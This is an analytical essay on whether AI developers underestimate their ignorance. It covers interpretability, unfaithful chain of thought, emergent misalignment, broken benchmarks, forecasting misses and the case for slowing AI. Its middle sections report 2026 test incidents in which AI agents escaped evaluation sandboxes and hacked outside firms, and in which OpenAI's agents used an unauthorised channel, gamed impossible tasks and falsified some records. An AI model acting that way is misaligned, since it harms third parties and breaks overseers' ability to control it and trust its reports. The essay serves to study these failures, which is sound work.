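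Changing the features changes what the model does, so they are more than labels. Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. That meets part of Ylikoski's test for real understanding, which is being able to say what would happen if things were different.

Features also combine into circuits, which show steps in a calculation. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Amodei expects that a model contains millions of circuits, and Anthropic had found only a small number by hand. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who published the method in 2025, said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which suggests they were not overrating their understanding.

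Some methods have seemed to explain a model when they didn't. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a model to call it, say, a bird. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's parameters with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and some of the most popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps had looked right because they outlined the bird, which is where people would expect the evidence to be.

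In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They applied them to language models with random parameters and found features that an automatic scoring method rated about as interpretable as those from trained models. A sensible description of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it, although features from trained models can be real, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature plainly affected the model's behavior. Neuroscientists could draw the same lesson from Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study, but interpretability researchers have an advantage over them, since they can make a version of the system that has learned nothing and check whether their method gives different results.

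Developers can't reliably learn how a model works by asking it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. The model had presumably learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of examples.

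Experts with much the same evidence disagreed in spring 2025 about what it implied. In March, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind announced that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and that they would give the technique lower priority. A month later, Amodei wrote that the field was on the verge of cracking interpretability "in a big way". He said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

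Those dates haven't passed, so we can't yet say that he was overconfident. He also gave a reason to doubt that the work would finish in time, since he thought AI might become extremely powerful as soon as 2026 or 2027.

In the summer of 2026, developers still relied heavily on reading what their models did and the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked, known as the chain of thought. OpenAI's investigators used both to find out why its agents had attacked another company in July. The written reasoning was in ordinary language and very informative, but a chain of thought can leave things out. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. In those cases, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

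### A result that surprised the specialists

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user about them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow task had led to harmful behavior on unrelated ones. The effect disappeared when they kept the faulty code but changed the requests in the training examples so that the user asked for it for a computer security class.

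Before publishing, one research team showed other researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising. This is unusually good evidence that experts failed to see something coming, because most such claims rely on what people remember thinking. The survey recorded the respondents' expectations before they knew which results were real, so they couldn't claim afterward to have expected them.

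Surprising results don't prove that specialists are overconfident, because researchers run thousands of experiments and publicise the odd results. Suppose specialists correctly give each of 100 strange outcomes a 5% chance. About five will happen, and each will make the specialists look wrong. To show that they were badly calibrated, we would need their estimates for many experiments chosen before anyone knew the results.

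Later in 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. It appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. This finding is more troubling because researchers could probably have discovered emergent misalignment years earlier, at very little cost, if anyone had thought to look.

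### Forecasts that missed in both directions

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. Chance decided whether they could use AI on each task. These were people who used AI, not people who built it, but METR also asked machine-learning researchers and economists to predict the outcome. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results come to:

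| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning researchers' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

The measurement is rough because there were so few programmers, but none of the forecasts falls inside METR's 95% interval of about 102 to 139 minutes. Even after doing the work themselves, the programmers estimated that the tools had saved them time. Nobody had shown them how long the same task would have taken without the tools, so even months of daily practice gave them no feedback on whether the tools saved time.

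METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no change. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those may have been the tasks where it helped most. The first trial is therefore a poor guide to what AI tools can do now, but it is still good evidence that both programmers and AI researchers can be confident and wrong about how useful a tool is.

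Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) how likely an AI system was to perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

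The institute also asked about three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these tests and the Olympiad, the experts on average gave AI about a 25% chance of doing as well as it did, and the superforecasters gave it about 10%. In 2026 the institute said recent results suggested that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

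The four misses out of four aren't independent mistakes, because anyone who underestimated the growth in spending on AI would have missed all four. If the results had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have implied about a 0.2% chance of all four happening. If one common cause decided everything, that chance could have been as high as 8.6%, the probability they gave the result they thought least likely. The misses are moderate evidence that the experts were overconfident, and stronger evidence that the superforecasters, who knew less about AI and did worse, were overconfident.

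Experts were too pessimistic about test scores and too optimistic about how much time the tools saved. A model can solve a neatly stated problem and still slow down someone working on a large old program with unwritten rules. Because the errors went in both directions, experts can't correct them by always expecting more or always expecting less. Their main fault looks like overprecision, which they can correct by giving wider ranges.

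### Faults in the tests

Developers judge their models mostly by benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with automatic scoring. Several of the best-known benchmarks had serious faults that went unnoticed for more than a year.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, after paying 93 software developers to look for faulty problems and remove them. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a perfect programmer would have scored about 84% without luck or prior knowledge of the answers.

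By then the leading models were scoring around 80%, and progress seemed to have slowed. The models were approaching the limits of the test, which someone who trusted the benchmark could have mistaken for the limits of AI's programming ability. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates scores. It recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but found faults in that one too in a later audit in 2026.

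FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems, and Epoch's early spot checks suggested that no more than about one in ten had an error. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Some corrections may have been minor, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, Epoch's estimate was far too low. This is close to a pure example of experts underestimating how much they don't know, even though they were carefully looking for their own mistakes.

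Better models probably helped to expose these faults. When models failed nearly every problem in FrontierMath, a wrong answer in the answer key didn't change any model's score. The faulty problems stood out once models could solve most of the others.

Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that some models have already seen the benchmark questions and says that their results "can only be trusted to an extent". In August it announced a trial with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners, in which outsiders test one of its smaller models on confidential questions that the company can't see or use to prepare later models. But old announcements gave each benchmark score to a decimal place, and few of the scores came with a warning that a sixth of the questions might be broken.

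### What the operators believed about their tests

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help hackers by giving it a practice target to break into. In 2026, models from four companies attacked real organisations during such tests. The companies' accounts of these attacks are the best evidence in this section on whether developers underestimate their ignorance, because they record both what staff believed and what was true.

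*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were online, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the security firm that built the tests, knew this. The earliest incident was in April, and its records had existed for about three months when Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced a breach of its own. Anthropic had found all three incidents by 24 July.

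Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model entered a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. Someone who had put the chance at 1 in 20,000 for any single run would have been almost exactly right, and should also have expected about seven such runs in total. A failure can be extremely unlikely each time and nearly certain over a year's testing. (The runs weren't really independent, since four of the six were of the same test, and all of them depended on one mistake in the set-up.)

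The account doesn't include any estimate that staff made beforehand, but their actions are also evidence of what they believed. Anthropic told its models in writing that there was no internet connection, and it lists checking the connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. A person who thought there was even a 1% chance of reaching a real company would surely have checked. Haste or a shortage of staff could partly explain the omission, but the instruction to the models is hard to explain unless staff were wrongly confident that there was no connection.

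That belief was about a network connection, not a neural network. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. But it didn't fully know its models either, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped. Anthropic says this fits the idea that more advanced models behave better, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish it.

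Meta and Google both learned from a supplier, Irregular, that their models had hacked outside firms during testing. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta found out only when Irregular told it. They also report that OpenAI's models hacked an unidentified institution during the same Irregular test, an incident separate from the larger one at OpenAI. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and the Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* dates Irregular's warning to Google to late July.

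Google said its model had acted appropriately because it did no damage and stopped after identifying the companies as real. The company thought the event didn't warrant public disclosure, but outside observers disagreed. Even if Google is right about how Gemini behaved, it had still been wrong about its own test for weeks.

Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that, according to a source, the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected the tests to run. Each side may have felt sure a safeguard was in place because it assumed the other had handled it. All four companies trusted the same supplier, so their shared belief that the tests were sealed was little stronger as evidence than one company's belief.

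OpenAI's larger incident had a different cause. OpenAI ran the tests on its own infrastructure, and its staff had tested and validated the isolated environment, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). They intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another, but from May onwards some agents had both. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were in contact and about 700 joined the attack.

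Three investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records they examined. Developers who learn about their models by reading such records now have to allow for this falsification.

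OpenAI had several chances to discover its mistake:

- In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorised channel and saw agents reach the internet.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared service, a security team opened an investigation, repaired the faults it knew of and let the tests resume. Its leaders didn't know what the other team had seen in May.

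The agents attacked Hugging Face within a week of that restart. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

OpenAI could have said in May that it simply didn't know, but by July it had evidence that it had misunderstood the tests, and its staff restarted them thinking they had fixed the problem. This is the clearest case in this section of people underestimating how much they didn't understand. It was a failure of the organisation more than of any one expert, since no single person seems to have had all the facts and dismissed them. OpenAI agrees that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

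There were two more things OpenAI didn't know. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had a task that was impossible by accident. Of the tasks that agents discussed in the unauthorised channel, 93% came from the unsolved 198. The faulty benchmark helped to produce an attack, whereas such faults normally produce a misleading score.

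OpenAI also discovered afterwards that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded them, although nobody had decided to teach this behavior. The developers understood every step of the training procedure but did not know what the model was learning from it.

Some of the evidence is more favourable to OpenAI. Repeating the test with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had also built monitors that read agents' reasoning, and had used them on many training runs, but not on these tests. It says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but its investigators had used hindsight to make the monitors better at spotting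 this kind of behaviour, so they could do worse on a different kind of incident.

The incidents have made part of Amodei's April 2025 essay outdated. He wrote that unexpected behaviour in models had not yet reached major levels of concern, but OpenAI now describes the July attack as a warning shot for itself and the world.

### Whether the people who decide understand

At OpenAI, the people who restarted the tests were not the ones who had seen the agents go online. A company can have information in its records and still make decisions without it.

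Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that it is becoming more common for developers to vouch for the safety of AI systems they don't understand well. Developers support a decision to deploy with documents such as a system card, which describes a model and its tests, or a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the past, a good safety case was a sign that its writers understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. Barrett and colleagues think this inference is no longer safe, because staff work under great time pressure and AI can now produce a coherent document that no human has thought through.

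If Barrett and colleagues are right, AI developers have a new way to overrate their knowledge. An executive who reads 200 well-organised pages about a model may feel that the company understands it, much as people rate their own understanding of something higher when they hear that scientists can explain it. Barrett and colleagues propose that each decision-maker show that they can explain the safety argument, make predictions from it and challenge it, and also write down what they don't understand and whether it matters.

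They tried the idea on a fictional robotics company and on a published argument that advanced AI will kill everyone. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding for the exercise but haven't yet given them to anyone, so their paper contains no evidence on how executives at real AI companies would score.

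## Whether expert ignorance is a reason to hold back powerful AI

An argument for claim D, that developers should deploy powerful AI with more caution than they themselves think necessary, needs at least four premises:

1. Developers can't predict well enough how their systems will behave.
2. They underestimate how much they can't predict.
3. Some failures would be severe and hard to reverse.
4. Waiting, or going slowly, would teach people enough to be worth its cost.

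The conclusion is that developers should deploy powerful AI more slowly than they choose to.

People who accept some version of the conclusion want very different things. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for stopping. Their proposed treaty, part of which Barrett and colleagues reprint, would bar countries from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or permitting any work that materially advances towards it.

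In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legal speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, reports that more than 1,300 employees of US AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to create tools for pacing this kind of automated development. Dean Ball, who also signed, says in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. "Slower" can therefore mean anything from a complete halt to a smaller acceleration than would otherwise have happened.

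The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, however, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that restricting it would probably make people less safe. Some governments also oppose a slowdown. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold China back.

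### A small model of delay

Suppose a company is ready to release a system that has a hidden fault with probability *p*. If the fault is there, releasing the system causes a loss of *L*. Delaying the release costs *c*, and if there is a fault, the company finds and fixes it during the delay with probability *q*.

If the company releases now, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it waits first, the expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. Waiting is better when

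*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose *L* is 100 and *c* is 0.5, in the same unit, and *q* is 0.5. If *p* is 2%, waiting prevents an average loss of 1 and causes a loss of 0.5, so it is worthwhile. If *p* is 0.5%, waiting prevents an average loss of only 0.25, so it isn't. The break-even value of *p* is 1%.

If *q* is zero, waiting is never worthwhile, however likely the fault is. Ignorance is a reason to wait only if people would learn something in the meantime. A company that understands its system badly gains nothing by delaying release for a year if it would understand the system no better by then.

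It may still have good reason never to release the system. Withholding it permanently is better than releasing it if *p* × *L* is greater than everything people would gain from the system, whatever the value of *q*. Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument of this kind, which is why they want a halt rather than a delay.

In this model, an overconfident company underestimates *p*. If the evidence justifies an estimate of 2% but the company believes 0.5%, it releases the system at once and does worse by 0.5, on average, than if it had waited. But the error changes the decision only if the break-even point lies between the two estimates. A company that believes 3% when it should believe 6% still waits, and one that believes 0.1% when it should believe 0.4% is still right to release.

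### Drugs that nobody can explain

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that developers can't fully predict how their systems will behave. Narayanan and Kapoor think policies that depend on identifying risks before deployment are poorly suited to AI, because its risks are so hard to identify that early. They mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations because its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

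The disagreement is about whether developers can predict how a powerful AI will behave well enough to release it. People often know what something does without knowing how it does it. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials show that it helps, though researchers still argue about how it works. If patients can reasonably take lithium without knowing how it works, it isn't obvious why people need an explanation of a neural network before they use one.

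How well people need to predict an AI's behavior also depends on whether somebody can catch its mistakes. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, the philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine a security service whose AI flags an unarmed man as a threat. Nobody could have predicted the error, but an officer checks the video, sees that the man has no weapon and leaves him alone. If the same AI controlled a weapon that fired by itself, nobody could check first. Wood and Rebera conclude that people with good judgment can use opaque systems responsibly if they have a minimum knowledge of what the systems do.

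Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, gave the best-known reply to the comparison with drugs in *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019). He began with modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake by a mechanism its leaflet describes as unknown. He wrote that people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer now and leave the explanation for later. He accepted that the debt can be worth having, since unexplained drugs have saved many lives, but he thought it becomes more dangerous as it accumulates. Doctors who know how two drugs work can often predict a bad interaction between them. Otherwise, somebody has to test the combination, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of drugs. In practice, doctors discover many interactions after the drugs are on sale.

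This reply has some force for AI, because companies increasingly connect models to each other and to software that people also only partly understand. Nobody had meant to test the combination of OpenAI agents that together attacked Hugging Face.

Drug trials also have advantages over AI tests. The tablets in a pharmacy are chemically the same as those in the trial, while developers replace their models every few months and users ask questions that no tester thought of. A drug usually harms patients separately, so a trial with 3,000 patients gives doctors 3,000 chances to notice a common side effect, whereas a fault in a widely used model could affect all its users on the same day. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which a tablet cannot do. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, reasoned about whether its targets were real before deciding what to do.

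Tests of AI have misled people even in medicine. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor write that in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it got credit for "predicting" cases that doctors had already recognised.

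The comparison with drugs is a counterexample to the claim that nobody should use what they can't explain. But premise 1 still applies to AI developers, because doctors who prescribe lithium rely on trials whose quality AI developers can't yet match.

### Overconfidence and racing

Yudkowsky and Soares defend premise 2 in the strongest terms. A chapter of their book compares AI research with alchemy, whose practitioners were confident without any science to justify it. Developers' own records support a narrower claim, that some companies were badly wrong about their tests and that experts have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress.

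Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI specialists are overconfident, but about how useful their systems are. They say GPT-4's reported top-10% score on the bar exam is very weak evidence that it can practise law, because the exam mostly tests memorised knowledge. They conclude that the AI community consistently overestimates AI's real-world effects. A developer who makes this mistake may also overrate her system's dangers, so not every kind of overconfidence is a reason for delay.

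The head of a leading AI company is now asking for a slowdown, which poses a problem for premise 2. If developers already think they are going too fast, a failure to see the risks can't be the only reason for their speed.

Two other causes are possible under the model. Suppose a company estimates *p* correctly at 2% but would bear only a tenth of the loss, with the rest falling on other people. Waiting saves the company 0.1 on average and costs it 0.5, so it releases the system. Competition makes this worse by raising the company's private cost of delay, because customers may leave for a rival. Society loses little when they do, since they still get an AI system. Amodei makes a similar point when he says that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time without the loss of their commercial advantage.

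The conclusion can therefore be true even if premise 2 is false, but premise 2 still matters for choosing a remedy. If companies understand the risks and are merely racing, an agreement among them might be enough. If they also misjudge the risks, they could all keep to the agreement and still release a dangerous system, so outsiders have to check their estimates. Amodei proposes both limits on the rate of progress and outside evaluators who would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Opponents of a slowdown can accept the evaluators without the limits. Amodei reports that the White House's accord with AI companies recommended steps similar to his proposal for evaluators, although Trump had rejected a slower pace.

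### How bad a failure could be

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a more capable swarm of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be severe, but people recover from losses of that size, so his forecast supports only half of premise 3 unless the damage keeps growing as AI becomes more powerful, which he also expects.

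Yudkowsky and Soares need no such extension. Barrett and colleagues break their argument into four claims:

- People can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
- Systems trained in this way will not have goals compatible with human survival, because developers can neither specify those goals nor inspect them.
- A superintelligence with the wrong goals would overpower any human attempt to control it.
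- The first lethal failure would be final, and the system would hide its goals until it was too late to stop it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of risk speculative. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone put it in charge of something dangerous. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, since developers can look for it by examining the insides of a system and by using other AI. Society also has defences outside the AI system, such as financial controls and safety regulations.

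Narayanan and Kapoor published this argument in April 2025, and the attack on Hugging Face counts against part of it. The agents broke in during a test, when nobody had trusted them with access to another company's systems or decided whether they were reliable enough for such work. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this was the sort of small failure they had in mind, because OpenAI contained the agents and then tightened its controls.

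That answer is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the main dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect early failures to be survivable, but they think a sufficiently capable system would behave well until it could win. Incidents with weaker systems can show how often things go wrong and how well companies respond, but not what a much stronger system would do.

The attack on Hugging Face also affects what developers should slow down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were working inside OpenAI.

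### What people would learn from waiting

Amodei expresses the difficulty with premise 4 by asking, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks those who proposed pausing AI in 2023 had no good answer. Models at that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and he believes another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the model, he is claiming that *q* was close to zero in 2023 and is now large. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his uses for the time, including interpretability, longer testing and better day-to-day operations.

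Nobody has measured *q* for a year of such research. Some evidence suggests that *q* can be high for better operations, even with very little effort. Anthropic, for example, found its models' break-ins almost as soon as it looked for them. A company that hasn't done the easy checks can learn a lot by doing them during a short delay.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion between Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra describes Narayanan's contrary view to him. On this view, developers of a self-driving car or an AI travel agent have to test it in real conditions to find failures they can learn from. If that is right, a system kept in the laboratory for another year may come out with most of its faults undiscovered.

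Thalidomide is the most famous case of a delay that prevented harm, and it supports both views. In September 1960 a company applied to sell the drug in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence that the drug was safe. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew it after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. It had injured around 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. Kelsey had not predicted birth defects, so waiting protected Americans from an unknown unknown, but only because people in other countries were already taking the drug. If every country had waited without better tests, they might all have learned much less.

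This favours careful use on a small scale over simple waiting, provided the first failures are survivable. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the first failures won't be survivable, so neither waiting nor cautious use of current techniques would help much. But Barrett and colleagues point out that the book's argument leaves out other ways of training AI that might be safer. If such methods are possible, researchers could use the time gained by waiting to develop them. Barrett and colleagues add that the case for a treaty needs two further claims, which Yudkowsky and Soares argue far less fully: that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe, and that countries must agree to it now.

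### Doubting the pessimists too

If experts underestimate how much they don't know, the experts who predict disaster may be doing so too. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) makes this argument against Anthropic, which said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. The blogger points out that the same people worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a model that now seems quaint. OpenAI, where several of Anthropic's founders then worked, took about nine months to release the full version because it feared misuse. The blogger also says a pause by competitors would be convenient for Anthropic while it has billions of dollars coming in.

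Anyone who counts developers' failed assurances against them should also count their false alarms, though one harmless release doesn't show that the fear about it was badly calibrated.

Doubt greatly weakens a confident prediction of doom. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* works only if all four of its claims are true. If each claim is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%. If each is 50% likely, the chance is about 6%. The four claims are much easier to accept as possibilities than as the certainty stated in the book's title.

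But a 6% chance is still far above the model's break-even point of 1%. Doubting a reassuring expert can also push the estimate up. Suppose a developer puts *p* at 0.5%. An outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that this is right, a 25% chance that the true figure is ten times higher, and a 25% chance that it is ten times lower. Her average is about 1.5%, because the higher figure would add 4.5 points to the developer's estimate, while the lower one would subtract only 0.45. That average is above the break-even point, so she should want to wait, even though she thinks the developer is equally likely to be wrong in either direction.

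General distrust of experts is therefore a reason to wait when the possible loss is far larger than the harm from delay. It would not be one if waiting were worthwhile only above a 50% chance of that loss.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this reasoning. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes or an accurate model of them. Estimates of the risk are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. It is even uncertain whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Restricting AI to a few companies might keep it away from terrorists, but if thousands of products then depended on one company's model, attackers could exploit a single flaw in all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom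 on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

They are right that nobody should treat a guess about *p* as a measurement, including the figures in this model. The model is useful for showing what a person has to believe to favour delay. People who refuse to estimate the risk still have to judge how large it is. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan concludes about preparations for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track", and he couldn't think that without some rough view of how large the risks are.

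Their alternative to restriction is resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they accept that AI will have effects nobody can foresee and argue that institutions should prepare to react quickly instead of relying on the "false comfort of prediction". In the model, resilience reduces *L*. Better backups, for example, would limit the damage from many kinds of attack, including ones that nobody has imagined. Resilience is therefore a good response to unknown unknowns, except for failures that nobody would survive.

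### The victims of delay

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, every year of delaying it will cause deaths like his, and the victims will be hard to identify.

Doctors have sometimes waited too long for more evidence. Joseph Lau and colleagues (1992) combined the trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, in chronological order. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that the drug reduced the odds of death by about a quarter. Researchers then ran 25 more trials, with 34,542 patients, which hardly changed the estimate. In the model's terms, *q* had become very small while *c* was still large. Many of the patients who received a placebo in those later trials could have had a treatment that worked.

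Whether delaying AI would save lives depends heavily on how bad the worst failure could be. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a new generation of AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, so postponing it for a year would lead to 600,000 more deaths. Suppose also that developers have a 50% chance of finding a hidden fault during that year. If the fault would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay saves lives on balance as long as the chance of a fault is above 0.015%. If the fault would kill a million people, the delay leads to more deaths than it prevents, even if the fault is certain to exist. Two people could agree completely about how little developers know and still disagree about delay because one of them thinks extinction is possible.

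Delay may do less harm than it seems, because people adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign them. If hospitals will spend years learning to use the models they already have, they lose less than a year of benefits when the next model arrives a year late. Slow adoption weakens one argument against a slowdown, but it also gives some support to the view that AI's dangers will spread slowly.

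Officials who oppose a slowdown mostly worry about rivals. If one country waits and another doesn't, the first may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a rival will soon release a system with the same fault and cause the same loss. With *p* at 2%, a delay then prevents an average loss of 0.4 instead of 1, which is less than the 0.5 lost by waiting. A delay that would be worthwhile if everyone joined can therefore be a mistake for one country or company acting alone.

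Amodei largely accepts the argument about rivals, which is why he wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and also try to reach an agreement with it. But building powerful AI first doesn't protect a country from a fault in its own system, so "whoever wins AI wins" is true only if the winner can control what it has built.

### When to stop waiting

Another objection is that developers will never fully understand a complex system, so people who demand understanding before deployment can keep demanding it forever. This is a sound objection to requiring complete understanding, but a weaker one to weighing what people would learn from each further delay.

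Suppose the company starts with *p* at 2% and can repeat its delay, with a 50% chance each time of finding a fault that is still there. Each time it finds nothing, the fault becomes less likely:

| | Chance of a fault | Average loss that another delay would prevent | Worth a cost of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.0% | 1.00 | Yes |
| After one delay with nothing found | 1.0% | 0.51 | Barely |
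| After two | 0.5% | 0.25 | No |

The company should therefore release the system after two delays, although there is still a 1 in 200 chance of a fault it doesn't understand at all. If its second search has the same blind spots as its first, *q* will be lower the second time, and the company should stop delaying sooner, with more risk remaining.

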